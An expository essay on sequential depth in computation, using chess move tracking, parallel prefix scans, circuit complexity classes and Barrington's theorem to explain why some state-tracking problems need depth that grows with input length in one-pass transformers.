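# Sequential depth: why following a chess game from its moves resists parallel computation, and what that means for models that answer in one pass

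## Total work and the longest chain of dependent steps

Sequential depth, or serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations in a computation in which each operation needs the result of the one before. It is different from the total amount of computing. A thousand processors can divide a large amount of work among themselves, but none of them can start a step before its input exists. Computer scientists have studied this distinction since the first parallel machines. It matters again because the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, does an enormous amount of computing in parallel and rather little in sequence.

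A chess game makes a convenient example. Here are nine plies (a ply is one move by one player) in source-target notation, which gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches without naming the piece:

> d2d4 d7d5 c2c4 e7e6 e2e3 g8f6 f1d3 d5c4 d3c4

We can't reliably judge who is better without knowing where the pieces stand, and working that out takes some care. The last ply, d3c4, gives the squares a piece moved between but not which piece it was. The latest earlier ply to touch d3 was f1d3, so the piece came from f1. Nothing had moved to or from f1 before that, so it is the bishop that starts every game there. White's c2c4 had put a pawn on c4, Black's d5c4 captured it with the pawn that came from d7, and the bishop now captures that black pawn. Each side has lost one pawn, and Black is to move.

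The same four characters can describe different events after different openings. After d2d3 d7d5 c2c4 d5c4, the move d3c4 is a pawn capturing a pawn. After d2d4 d7d5 c2c4 d5c4 d1d3 g8f6, it is a queen capturing a pawn. To know what a late move did, a reader must know what earlier moves left on its two squares, and what those moves did depends in turn on what was on their own squares.

State tracking means working out a system's final state from its starting state and a list of updates. The notation affects how hard this is. Standard chess notation would write the last move as Bxc4, where B stands for bishop, which reveals part of the answer. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves its result on the difficulty of tracking chess for source-target notation, which gives the squares a piece moves from and to. The paper notes that standard notation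 may make the task easier.

### Work, depth and width

The work of a computation is the total number of elementary operations it performs. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, and its width is the number of operations that can run at the same time.

Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions. Someone who keeps a running total does them one after another, at a depth of 999. Enough helpers could instead add the numbers in pairs, computing 500 sums at once, then 250 sums of those sums, then 125, and so on, until one number remains after ten rounds. The work is still 999 additions, but the depth drops from 999 to 10, and the first round needs a width of 500. This method works because regrouping the terms doesn't change the total.

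A different set of 1,000 updates starts from a hundred-digit number. Each update squares the current number, divides the square by a fixed hundred-digit number and keeps the remainder. No update can begin until the previous one has finished. If each update counts as one operation, the procedure as written has a depth of 1,000, and 500 processors finish it no sooner than one.

Depth is a property of a procedure as written. The running total was a chain of 999 dependent updates, and regrouping the additions shortened it. The depth of a problem is the depth of the shallowest procedure that solves it within some limit on work. A list of chess moves also looks like a chain, and combining the moves in a tree shortens it, but more operations must run in parallel.

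In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call the two kinds of problem "wide" and "deep", and illustrate them with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently; in a hard one, each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as a single hard one, but more processors speed up only the stack. They object that the literature on scaling up neural networks usually reports computation as a single number, as if width and depth were interchangeable. The illustration is good, but their remark that no algorithm can shortcut the hard puzzle is looser than their own definitions, which concern how depth grows with the size of the input. A nine-by-nine grid has a fixed size.

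The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard estimate of what a serial portion costs in 1967. If a fraction *s* of a program's running time is strictly serial and the rest divides perfectly among *p* processors, the program speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *p*).

Suppose a chess program spends 10 seconds replaying a very long move list and 90 seconds examining independent continuations from the final position. With 100 processors, the 90 seconds shrink to 0.9, so the total falls from 100 seconds to 10.9 and the program runs about 9.2 times as fast. Even with a million processors it would take at least 10 seconds, so the speed-up can never exceed ten. Amdahl's law, which describes this limit, takes the serial fraction as given. Theorists use circuits to study whether the replay could be done in fewer dependent steps, which depends on the problem and not on any particular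 program.

### Circuits and the ladder of classes

A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes a function such as "and", "or" or "not" from the wires that reach it, and the answer leaves at the other end. The number of gates measures the total work, and the depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a solution to a problem is a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. Merrill and colleagues also require that a machine with very little memory be able to construct each circuit, so that nobody can build hard-to-compute answers into the wiring.

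Depth is a meaningful measure only when circuit size is limited. Any yes-or-no question about *n* bits has a very shallow circuit that amounts to a lookup table with an entry for every possible input, but for 1,000 bits the number of entries can be 302 digits long. The usual limit is polynomial size, which means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. With a limit of *n*², 1,000 bits allow a million gates. Liu and colleagues point out that making a network shallower often requires an exponential increase in width, and they count such solutions as inefficient.

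Theorists sort problems within that limit into classes. Five of these classes come up repeatedly in research on state tracking, and each contains the one above it in the table.

| Class | What it allows for inputs of length *n* | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Polynomial size and constant depth; gates can compare a count with a threshold | Did more than half of the members vote for the motion? |
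| NC1 | Polynomial size and depth proportional to log *n*; gates have two inputs | Does an applicant satisfy a rule built from nested "and", "or" and "not" clauses? |
| L | Working memory proportional to log *n* | Do two-way railway lines connect one station with another? |
| NC | Polynomially many processors and time bounded by a power of log *n* | Can a group of men and women all pair off with willing partners? |
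| P | Time bounded by a power of *n* on one processor | What does the last cell of a spreadsheet show if each yes-or-no cell can draw on any earlier cells? |

The vote needs a single threshold gate, whatever the size of the membership. The eligibility rule needs more gates because its clauses are nested. But even a badly lopsided rule can be rearranged into an equivalent one of logarithmic depth. Logarithms grow slowly. The base-two logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, and that of a million is about 20.

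L limits memory, while the neighbouring classes limit depth. On a map with a million stations, marking one station takes 20 bits. A machine with L's memory limit has room for only a small, fixed number of these markers, far too few to list the stations it has visited, but it can still determine whether a route exists between two stations. L belongs on the ladder because circuits whose depth grows as the square of log *n* can reproduce any computation done within this memory limit.

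*Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that ordinary algorithms solve the pairing problem in polynomial time, and that theorists had known since the 1980s of a fast parallel method that used random bits and succeeded only with high probability. In June 2026 Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf posted a proof that the problem can be solved quickly in parallel without randomness, which places it in NC. For some forty years the problem was not known to be in NC, but that did not prove it lay outside. Other tasks may likewise look sequential only because nobody has yet found a fast parallel method.

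Many later cells in the spreadsheet can reuse one intermediate result, whereas each part of the eligibility rule feeds into only one larger clause. Because of this reuse, the rearrangements that flatten a nested rule don't seem to work on the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet problem is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P.

The statement can't be made stronger than "seems to". In symbols, the ladder is TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NC ⊆ P, where ⊆ means "lies within". These inclusions are theorems. Each is also believed to be strict, meaning that the larger class contains problems the smaller one lacks, but nobody has proved this for any of the four steps. As Merrill and colleagues acknowledge, no polynomial-time problem is known for certain to lie outside TC0. It remains logically possible that constant depth is enough for everything in P, although hardly any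 theorist expects it.

Dates matter here because AI systems were producing new mathematics so quickly in 2026. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a September paper on when transformers can do without written reasoning, still had to assume that constant-depth threshold circuits fail on a standard NC1-complete problem. In October, OpenAI proved that random bits add nothing to the power of logarithmic memory, a result that Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) discusses. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The October and November results settle old, related questions, but they don't prove that any two classes on the ladder are different or equal.

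### Two meanings of "inherently sequential"

The literature on neural networks uses this phrase for two different things, and chess falls on opposite sides of them.

Merrill and colleagues consider NC1-hard problems. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it by a very shallow conversion, and complete if it also belongs to the class. If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, no NC1-hard problem has constant-depth circuits of polynomial size. One of their examples is finding where a given ball ends up after a list of swaps among five positions. Another is following a chess game written in source-target notation.

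Liu and colleagues count much deeper circuits as parallel. They call a problem parallel if threshold circuits of polynomial width can solve it at a depth bounded by some power of log *n*, and inherently serial if no such circuits exist. Their class of parallel problems, TC, is the same as NC. A threshold gate with many inputs can be replaced by a small network of two-input gates of logarithmic depth. This multiplies the circuit's depth by at most log *n*, so the depth is still bounded by a power of log *n*.

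Tracking the five balls is therefore inherently sequential in one paper's terms and parallel in the other's, though their mathematics doesn't conflict. The same is true of chess on an ordinary board. Because the board stays the same size as the move list grows, logarithmic depth is enough to follow the game. For 80 plies, that means about seven rounds of combining moves instead of 80 steps of replaying them. Merrill and colleagues write that problems outside TC0 "cannot be parallelized", which overstates the case. By the usual standards of parallel computing, an NC1 problem parallelises extremely well, even if, as conjectured, it cannot be solved at constant depth.

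From here on, "inherently serial" means only that a problem is solvable in polynomial time but outside NC, and "needs growing depth" means that it is outside TC0. Tracking a chess game on a fixed board needs growing depth, assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, but it is not inherently serial.

Both terms describe worst cases as inputs get longer. A list in which the knights only move back and forth is easy to follow at any length, and Liu and colleagues grant that a parallel method may solve most practical instances or give a good enough approximate answer. A classification also doesn't give the number of plies at which a particular network will stop tracking the board correctly. That number depends on the network's size and what it has learned, and finding it requires experiments.

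### What a transformer does in one pass

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a move such as d3c4 may be one token or several. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position first gathers information from the positions before it through attention, a weighted mixture whose weights depend on what those positions contain. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. A layer processes all positions at the same time, but it cannot start until the layer below has finished. The top layer's numbers at the last position give a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, or pass. To produce text, the system picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again, so a reply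 of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. If the model must answer "who is better?" with the single token "White" or "Black", it has one pass in which to reconstruct the board and judge it, and that pass goes through the same number of layers whether the game has lasted nine plies or ninety.

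## Combining moves in a tree instead of replaying them

We can compute a running total in a tree because adding 3 and then 5 is the same as adding 8, and we can work out the 8 without knowing the total so far. Chess moves can be combined in the same way if we treat each move as a function that turns one board into another. Two functions applied in succession make a third, which we can find without knowing the board it will act on. One processor can merge plies 1 and 2 while another merges plies 3 and 4, and in the next round a processor merges the two results.

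Composing functions is associative, so moves can be grouped in any way as long as their order is kept. Doing A and then the block "B, C" has the same effect as doing the block "A, B" and then C. Changing the order can change the position: after d5c4 and then d3c4, the piece from d3 stands on c4, but in the reverse order the piece from d5 does. The parallel program in *Data Parallel Algorithms* (Hillis and Steele, 1986) keeps the items in order so that it works for any associative operation.

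### Merging four moves by hand

To merge moves, we need a way to write the instructions down. For a plain move from square *s* to square *t*, a list with one entry per square is enough. Each entry gives the square that the contents came from. The entry for *t* is *s*, the entry for *s* is "empty", and the entry for each of the other 62 squares is that square itself. The same list handles captures, because no entry is *t*, so any piece that stood there is off the board.

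An earlier list *E* and a later list *L* merge into one list whose entry for each square *x* is *E*(*L*(*x*)), found by reading the entry for *x* in *L* and looking that entry up in *E*. If *L*(*x*) is "empty", the merged entry is also "empty".

The last four plies of the nine-ply opening were g8f6, f1d3, d5c4 and d3c4. One helper merges the first two and another merges the last two. In the second pair, d5c4 doesn't change d3, and d3c4 then moves the contents of d3 to c4, so the entry for c4 is d3. In the first pair, the entry for d3 is f1. Together, the two entries show that the contents of c4 came from f1.

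| Merged plies | c4 | d3 | d5 | f1 | f6 | g8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g8f6, f1d3 | c4 | f1 | d5 | empty | g8 | empty |
| d5c4, d3c4 | d3 | empty | empty | f1 | f6 | g8 |
| All four | f1 | empty | empty | empty | g8 | empty |

In every row, the entry for each of the other 58 squares is the square itself. The board position isn't needed until this point. Before these four plies, White's bishop stood on f1 and Black's knight on g8, so the bishop ends on c4 and the knight on f6. The white pawn that stood on c4 and the black pawn that stood on d5 don't appear in the bottom row because both were captured.

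A long sequence of moves can merge into a single swap. Merrill and colleagues construct twelve plies in which two black pieces trade places by way of the a- and c-files while a white piece shuttles between a1 and b1. In the merged list, the entry for a8 is c8 and the entry for c8 is a8, the five squares that the pieces only passed through are empty, and the entry for every other square is the square itself.

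Each list has 64 entries with 65 possible values each, so it takes 64 × log₂ 65, or about 385 bits. A merged list is the same size whether it covers two plies or eighty. Merging in pairs reduces 80 lists to 40, then 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, with any odd list carried over to the next round. This takes seven rounds and 79 merges.

The tree does about thirty times as many elementary operations as replaying the game, but in less than a tenth as many dependent steps. Each of its 79 merges consists of 64 independent look-ups, for a total of 5,056. Replaying the game changes only two squares per ply, or 160 in all.

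### Finding every position along the way

The tree gives the final position, but checking the moves requires the position after every ply. This is an instance of the prefix problem, which is to find all the running results of an associative operation. A parallel method for solving it is called a parallel prefix computation, or scan.

Hillis and Steele's method gives each ply its own processor, which starts with that ply's list. In the first round, each processor merges its list with the list one place earlier. The distance then doubles each round, to two places, then four, then eight. After round *j*, a processor's list covers the 2^*j* plies ending with its own, or the whole game so far if that is shorter. A processor stops once its list reaches back to the first ply. For *n* plies, *n* − 2^(*j*−1) processors are active in round *j*, so an 80-ply game takes 79 + 78 + 76 + 72 + 64 + 48 +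 16 = 433 merges in seven rounds.

Many of these merges cover overlapping stretches of the game. Hillis and Steele describe the extra operations as logically redundant, but accept them because the processors would otherwise be idle. Their machine, the Connection Machine, had up to 65,536 small processors and took about 200 microseconds to compute a running count across all of them.

A scan with two sweeps wastes less work. Gonzalez, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) describe this version in *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* and trace the scan to Stone (1973) and Blelloch (1990). For eight plies, the upward sweep first merges 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, then forms 1–4 and 5–8, and then 1–8. The downward sweep computes the missing sequences that start at ply 1. It joins 1–4 to 5–6 to get 1–6, then adds single plies to get 1–3, 1–5 and 1–7. This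 takes eleven merges in five rounds. According to lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara, this kind of scan takes roughly twice the work of the serial method.

In 1980, Ladner and Fischer's *Parallel Prefix Computation* showed how to reach the minimum depth without much extra work. The obvious method splits the list in half, finds the running results of both halves in parallel, and then merges the left half's final result into every result on the right. Applied recursively, this uses a number of merges proportional to *n* log *n*. Ladner and Fischer noticed that the right half needs only the final result from the left half, so the left half can use a design with fewer merges that delivers its final result on time and the others up to a round later. The complete circuit has depth exactly log₂ *n*, rounded up, and uses fewer than 4*n* merges.

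For a game of 64 plies, the costs of finding every running result compare as follows.

| Method | Rounds | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| One ply after another | 63 | 63 |
| Two sweeps | 11 | 120 |
| Ladner and Fischer | 6 | 168 |
| Hillis and Steele | 6 | 321 |

### Moves whose effect depends on the piece

The 64-entry list works because a plain move does the same thing to the board whichever piece makes it. The effect of some other chess moves depends on the piece. In source-target notation, White castles kingside with e1g1, which records the king's move but not the rook's move from h1 to f1. If a queen is on e1 instead, e1g1 doesn't change h1.

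The en passant rule causes a similar problem. It lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as though it had advanced only one. After a black pawn plays d7d5, a white pawn playing e5d6 removes it from d5, but a bishop making the same move removes nothing. Legality also depends on the piece, since a bishop can move from f1 to d3 and a rook cannot.

Promotion is easier because the notation names the new piece. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a benchmark for reconstructing chess positions from moves, gives the example e7e8q, where q stands for a queen. The list only needs to let an entry name a new piece instead of an earlier square. Four possible pieces in two colours add eight possible values to each entry, which lengthens the list from 385 bits to about 396.

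One could handle castling and en passant by attaching conditions to the list, such as "if e1 holds a king, then f1 takes its contents from h1". But merging two conditional lists can multiply the number of cases, and the description soon stops being short.

In a legal game from the usual starting position, the moves alone are enough to identify castling. The king starts on e1 and loses the right to castle as soon as it moves, and no other piece can stand on e1 until it has left. So e1g1 is castling exactly when no earlier ply started from e1. The same test works for the other castling moves, and it can run on every ply at the same time.

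En passant requires a second scan. The first scan ignores the rule, so it leaves a pawn captured this way on its square. That square is empty in the real game, so no legal move starts there until another piece arrives and overwrites the leftover pawn. The first scan therefore identifies every moving piece correctly, which shows which pawn moves were en passant captures. Adding the missing removals to those moves' lists and scanning again gives the right board after every ply. For 80 plies, the two scans take fourteen rounds of merging, plus the tests for en passant between them.

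All this assumes that the moves are legal, which is easy to check using the intermediate boards. Eighty processors can each take one ply and the board before it, and test whether the move obeys the rules. Merrill and colleagues define the tracking task so that a single illegal move makes the answer a null state. Every board before the first illegal move is correct, because only legal moves produced it, so the processor checking that move will detect the fault. Later boards may be nonsense, but they don't affect the answer, which is already null.

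A complete position includes more than the pieces. Walker and Lyons use 75 labels, of which 64 describe the squares and the other eleven record the side to move, castling rights, any en passant opportunity and two move counters. Once every board is available, processors can compute these eleven in parallel too, because the side to move alternates, castling rights depend on whether any move has started or ended on certain squares, and the counters only require counting moves. The 75 labels omit the history of earlier positions, which a player needs to claim a draw by repetition.

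### Why a fixed board guarantees logarithmic depth

A more general argument does not depend on the details of castling or pawns. A board of fixed size has finitely many positions, even after adding castling rights, en passant information and a null state for illegal games. Each possible ply is therefore a function from a finite set to itself, and a table with one row per position completely describes it. Merging two of these tables produces another of the same size. Each merge therefore takes the same amount of work however long the game lasts, and the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plies.

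Hillis and Steele use this argument to split program text into words and symbols. A machine with nine states reads the text one character at a time, and its next state depends on its current state and the character. They replace each character with a column that lists the next state for each of the nine possible current states. To merge two columns, a processor uses the entries of one to look up entries in the other, as with the chess lists. This takes much more computation per character than reading from left to right, but it finishes sooner on a long enough text.

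Nine rows are manageable, but a full table for chess is not. A square can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, which gives up to 13⁶⁴ arrangements, a number with 72 digits. Most of them could never arise in a game, but those that could are still far too many to list.

Ladner and Fischer's formula shows how much the choice of description matters. For a system with *s* states, they represent each update as an *s*-by-*s* grid of bits and merge two updates by multiplying their grids. A circuit that follows *n* updates then has a depth of about

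(1 + log₂ *s*) × log₂ *n*,

plus a constant that depends on the system. If the states are whole board arrangements, rounding the logarithms up gives 238 × 7, or 1,666 levels of gates for 80 plies, and each grid has more than 10¹⁴² bits. The 64-entry list follows the contents of squares instead, and these have only 65 possible origins: one of the 64 squares, or nowhere. With *s* = 65 the formula gives 8 × 7, or 56 levels, with 4,225 bits in each grid.

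The same caution applies to *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), which proves that a transformer whose depth grows as the logarithm of the number of updates can track any system with finitely many states. In the paper's construction, some of the network's widths grow in proportion to the number of states, and another grows with its square. The theorem settles how depth must grow for chess on a fixed board, but a network that treated each chess position as a separate state would be too large to build. A practical version would need a compact description of the moves, like the list of squares.

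### When a merged update stays short

Composing functions is always associative, but Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the difficulty of storing the composed functions can keep a scan from speeding up a chain of updates. A scan needs a family of functions that is closed, meaning that merging two members gives another member, and whose members all have compact descriptions. One can always get closure by choosing an enormous family, but there may be no practical way to write its members down.

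Functions of the form *ax* + *b* pass this test. For example, doubling a number and adding 1, then tripling the result and adding 4, is the same as multiplying by 6 and adding 7. Two numbers describe each function, and two numbers still describe the result after a thousand merges. This property also lets engineers train some recurrent networks in parallel. Quadratic functions fail the test because merging two of them gives a polynomial of degree four, and merging 80 can give one of degree 2⁸⁰, with more than 10²⁴ coefficients.

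Binary addition is an especially good case. When we add two long numbers by hand, we work from right to left, and each column depends on the carry from the one before. But a column can do only three things to the incoming carry. Two 1s produce a carry whether or not one comes in, two 0s stop it, and a 0 with a 1 passes it on. A block of columns also does one of these three things, so Ladner and Fischer describe a block of any length with two bits. Their design adds two 64-bit numbers with 632 gates at a depth of 14, instead of sending a carry through all 64 columns.

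The textbook *How to Compute a Moving Sum* (2025) says to find such descriptions by composing two updates and looking for a form that fits the originals and the result. Finding that form takes insight into the particular system. In chess, the useful form came from asking where each square's contents had been, rather than what they were.

A short description isn't enough unless it can also be applied quickly. For instance, the earlier chain of 1,000 squarings with remainders amounts to raising the starting number to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and taking the remainder. That description is very short, but the obvious way to apply it is to do the same 1,000 squarings in sequence.

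When the merged updates don't stay short, one can still try guessing the whole sequence of states and refining the guess. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) develops methods that do this. They replace each complicated update with a simple approximation near the guessed state, run a scan on the approximations, and use the result as the next guess. Gonzalez and colleagues report that methods of this type reach the exact sequence in no more repetitions than it has steps. In the worst case this saves no depth, since each repetition is at least as deep as one step. The gain depends on how fast the guesses improve for the given system.

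### Lookup tables

With enough width, no merging is necessary, because a lookup table could hold the final position for every possible list of 80 plies. Two levels are enough if gates can take any number of inputs. Each gate in the first level recognises one list, and each gate in the second produces one bit of the answer. Walker and Lyons' encoding has 20,480 possible moves, most of them illegal in any given position, so a complete table would need 20,480⁸⁰ entries, a number with 345 digits. Even with only 30 candidate moves per ply, the table would have about 10¹¹⁸ entries.

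Tables that cover only part of a game allow intermediate trade-offs between depth and table size. Liu, Ash and colleagues consider dividing a sequence of *T* updates into about √*T* chunks and looking up the effect of each chunk in one step. An 80-ply game becomes nine chunks of at most nine plies, which reduces the depth from 80 steps to nine. But a nine-ply table that ignores the game's structure needs at least 20,480⁹ entries, or about 6 × 10³⁸. The tree of merged lists has a depth of seven and runs at most 40 merges at once.

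Liu, Ash and colleagues rule out such tables by limiting width to a polynomial. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) notes that some systems with finitely many states do allow constant depth with a wider network.

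## Why tracking swaps needs more depth than counting

The number of rounds in a tree of merged updates grows with the logarithm of the list's length. For some systems, the depth doesn't have to grow at all, and the extra width is modest. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a light switch that each update either flips or leaves alone. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so we can count them instead of following the switch through the list. If the switch is off at the start, it is on at the end exactly when the number of flips is odd. Deciding whether a count is odd or even is called the parity problem.

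Two levels of threshold gates can determine whether the number of flips is odd. For a list of *n* updates, the first level has *n* gates, and gate number *k* outputs 1 if at least *k* of the updates are flips. A single gate in the second level adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates, subtracts those of the even-numbered gates and checks whether the result is at least 1. With five flips, the first five gates output 1 and the others output 0, so the result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With an even number of flips, the terms cancel to 0.

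A twelve-hour clock works in much the same way. If each update moves the hand forward by up to 11 hours, the final hour depends only on the total. Threshold gates can count that total because a seven-hour update is the same as seven one-hour updates. For 1,000 updates the total is at most 11,000, so the first level needs about 11,000 gates, and a few more levels compute the remainder after dividing by 12. Liu, Ash and colleagues fit such a counter into a single transformer layer. Attention averages all the updates so far, which amounts to adding them up, and the layer's small network converts each possible total into a remainder. That network's width grows in proportion to the number of updates, but the depth stays at one layer.

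These shortcuts depend on gates that can count. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, Barrington (1986) recounts that Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with only "and", "or" and "not" gates can't track even the light switch, however many wires each gate reads. Their result doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, which is rare in this field.

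### Order that reduces to counting

A toy car sits on a circular track with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. Each update either drives the car forward some distance or turns it around, so the order of the updates matters. Liu, Ash and colleagues track the car by counting. They count the turns before each drive and give the drive a minus sign if the number is odd, because the car is then facing backwards. They then add the signed distances and take the remainder on division by ten. If the car starts at 0, goes forward 3, turns, goes forward 5, turns again and goes forward 4, the sum is 3 − 5 + 4, which puts it at 2. All the turn counts can run at the same time, so the depth doesn't grow with the number of updates.

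The same method works for swaps of three balls. If the positions are numbered 0, 1 and 2, swapping positions *i* and *j* sends the ball at position *p* to *i* + *j* − *p*, modulo 3. The formula also holds for the ball that stays where it is. After a list of swaps, a ball's position is therefore the sum of the values *i* + *j* with alternating signs, plus or minus its starting position, modulo 3. Both the signs and the sum can be found by counting.

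Four balls take one more stage. Four positions split into two pairs in three ways: 12 and 34, 13 and 24, or 14 and 23. Every swap rearranges these three pairings, so we can track the pairings as though they were three balls. Once we know how the pairings have been rearranged, only four arrangements of the balls are possible. These differ only by double swaps, such as exchanging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The order of double swaps doesn't matter, so after rewriting each update to allow for the pairings, we can find the right arrangement by counting.

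A group is a collection of reversible updates that includes doing nothing, the reverse of every update and the combined effect of any two. S*n* is the group of all permutations, or rearrangements, of *n* objects. The word problem of a group is to find the combined effect of a list of its elements. A group is solvable if it consists of finitely many layers like those above, where the order within each layer stops mattering once the other layers are dealt with.

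The exact test for this is whether the group of updates is solvable. The commutator of two updates *a* and *b* is the sequence "do *a*, do *b*, undo *a*, undo *b*". If the order of *a* and *b* doesn't matter, the four steps cancel. All the commutators in a group, together with everything their combinations produce, form another group, which may be smaller. The original group is solvable if repeating this process on each new group eventually leaves only "do nothing".

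| System | Size of the group after each repetition |
|---|---|
| Light switch | 2, 1 |
| Twelve-hour clock | 12, 1 |
| Three balls (S3) | 6, 3, 1 |
| Four balls (S4) | 24, 12, 4, 1 |
| Five balls (S5) | 120, 60, 60, 60, … |

Barrington proves that constant-depth circuits can solve the word problem of any solvable group if they have gates that count modulo the group's size. Threshold gates can do this counting, so these problems lie in TC0.

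### Updates that can't be reversed

Groups describe only reversible updates. A capture in chess isn't reversible, because the merged list of squares no longer shows what stood on the target square. The simplest system with irreversible updates is a memory cell, where each update either replaces the stored value or does nothing. The final value is the one written last, and a single attention layer can find the last write in a list of any length.

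In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a cascade of simple parts, in which information passes only from earlier parts to later ones, can emulate any system with finitely many states. In the version of the theorem given in *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (Zimmermann, 2020), each part is either a bank of memory cells or a machine whose updates form a simple group, meaning one that doesn't break down into smaller groups. Liu, Ash and colleagues compare this to factoring whole numbers into primes.

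If all the groups involved are solvable, the simple ones are counters modulo a prime. Each stage of the cascade then takes constant depth, and the number of stages depends on the system, not on the length of the list. Liu, Ash and colleagues turn this into a transformer whose depth grows roughly as the square of the number of states, times a logarithm. Its width can be enormous. One term in their bound on the width has an exponent that doubles with each added state and is about a thousand for ten states.

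Some systems can be tracked with much less depth than this general bound. One of their examples is a walker in a corridor who steps left or right and stays put when a step would run into an end wall. The position depends on the order of the steps, because a step into a wall is lost. But no steps are lost after the walker's last moment at a wall, so counting the steps since then gives the position. A network can find that moment and count from it with a depth of two, however long the corridor is, provided it can also take maxima.

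### Why five objects are different

The table shows that S5 never shrinks to a single element. Its commutators are all even permutations, meaning they are made from an even number of swaps, because every swap in *a* or *b* occurs again when we undo it. The even permutations of five objects form a group of 60 elements called A5, which Merrill and colleagues also use in their training experiments. The commutators of A5 produce the whole of A5 again, so the group stays at 60 elements however many times we repeat the process.

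Two cycles of three show why. Let *P* move the ball in position 1 to position 2, the ball in 2 to 3 and the ball in 3 to 1. Let *Q* do the same with positions 3, 4 and 5, so the two cycles share only position 3.

| Step | Balls in positions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Do *P* | C A B D E |
| Do *Q* | C A E B D |
| Undo *P* | A E C B D |
| Undo *Q* | A E B D C |

Balls A and D are back where they started. Ball B has moved from position 2 to 3, C from 3 to 5 and E from 5 to 2, which is another cycle of three. By renumbering the positions, we can produce any cycle of three in this way from two others. Cycles of three generate all of A5, so we can still produce every permutation in A5 by combining cycles made this way.

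This takes at least five objects. Among four objects, two cycles of three share either all three of their objects or two of them. If they share all three, their commutator does nothing, and if they share two, it is a double swap. No cycles of three remain, and because double swaps commute, the next repetition leaves only "do nothing".

### Evaluating formulas with permutations

Suppose two input bits, *x* and *y*, control a list of four entries: *P* if *x* is on, *Q* if *y* is on, undo *P* if *x* is on, undo *Q* if *y* is on. If *x* is off, only *Q* and its reversal can remain, and they cancel. If *y* is off, *P* and its reversal cancel in the same way. If both bits are on, the four entries together produce a cycle of three. The balls therefore end up in a new arrangement only when both bits are on, so the list computes "*x* and *y*".

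The output has the same form as the inputs, so these lists can nest. The list above outputs the cycle 2 → 3 → 5 → 2. If the next level needs *P* instead, we renumber the positions throughout the list, which doesn't change its length. To compute "not", we add the reverse of the output cycle at the end. If the original answer is "yes", the two cycles cancel, and if it is "no", only the reversed cycle remains. We can merge this step into the last entry, so the length stays the same. This also gives us "or", because "*x* or *y*" means that *x* and *y* are not both off.

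Each level of "and" or "or" uses four copies of lists from the level below, so a formula of depth *d* becomes a list of at most 4^*d* permutations. Every problem in NC1 has circuits whose depth is some constant *c* times log₂ *n*, so the list has at most *n*^(2*c*) entries, which is polynomial in *n*. A balanced formula with 1,024 inputs has depth 10, so its list has up to 1,048,576 entries. *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs* (Cai and Lipton, 1994) reduced the length for a balanced formula of size *s* from *s*² to about *s*^1.81, or roughly 280,000 entries in this example.

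This is Barrington's theorem, usually cited from its 1989 journal version. Barrington's own proof uses two cycles that each move all five objects. *Word problems and embedding-obstructions in cellular automata groups on groups* (2025) describes the version with cycles of three objects as a common alternative.

Barrington's result was a surprise because Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul had conjectured in 1983 that a machine with a fixed number of states would need an exponentially long program to tell whether most of its input bits were on. Majority is in NC1, so a program of polynomial length is enough. Barrington explains why the conjecture seemed plausible by imagining a chimpanzee that cannot count, looks at one black or white square at a time and can remember only one of a fixed set of symbols, but has to follow a list of instructions to find out whether most of the squares are black.

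Barrington considers lists that produce one fixed permutation when all *n* inputs are on and leave the objects in their original order otherwise. With three objects, the length of such a list must grow at least in proportion to 2^*n*, whereas with five, a length of about *n*² is enough. The lower bound for three objects is proved without assuming any conjecture.

Barrington's theorem also shows how hard it is to track the balls. Each entry in the list depends on a single input bit, so a very shallow circuit can write out all the entries at once. Any method for finding the combined effect of a list of permutations can then be used to evaluate the original formula. The word problem of S5 is therefore NC1-hard, and since the tree of merged updates solves it in logarithmic depth, it is NC1-complete. If TC0 and NC1 are different, as most theorists believe, tracking five balls needs depth that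 grows with the length of the list.

Barrington proves the same for every finite group that isn't solvable. The turns of a Rubik's Cube generate such a group, since they can rearrange the eight corner pieces in any order. *Groups with ALOGTIME-hard word problems and PSPACE-complete compressed word problems* (2019) extends the argument to other groups in which suitable elements are commutators of two others, each of which is also a commutator, and so on for as many levels as the formula has.

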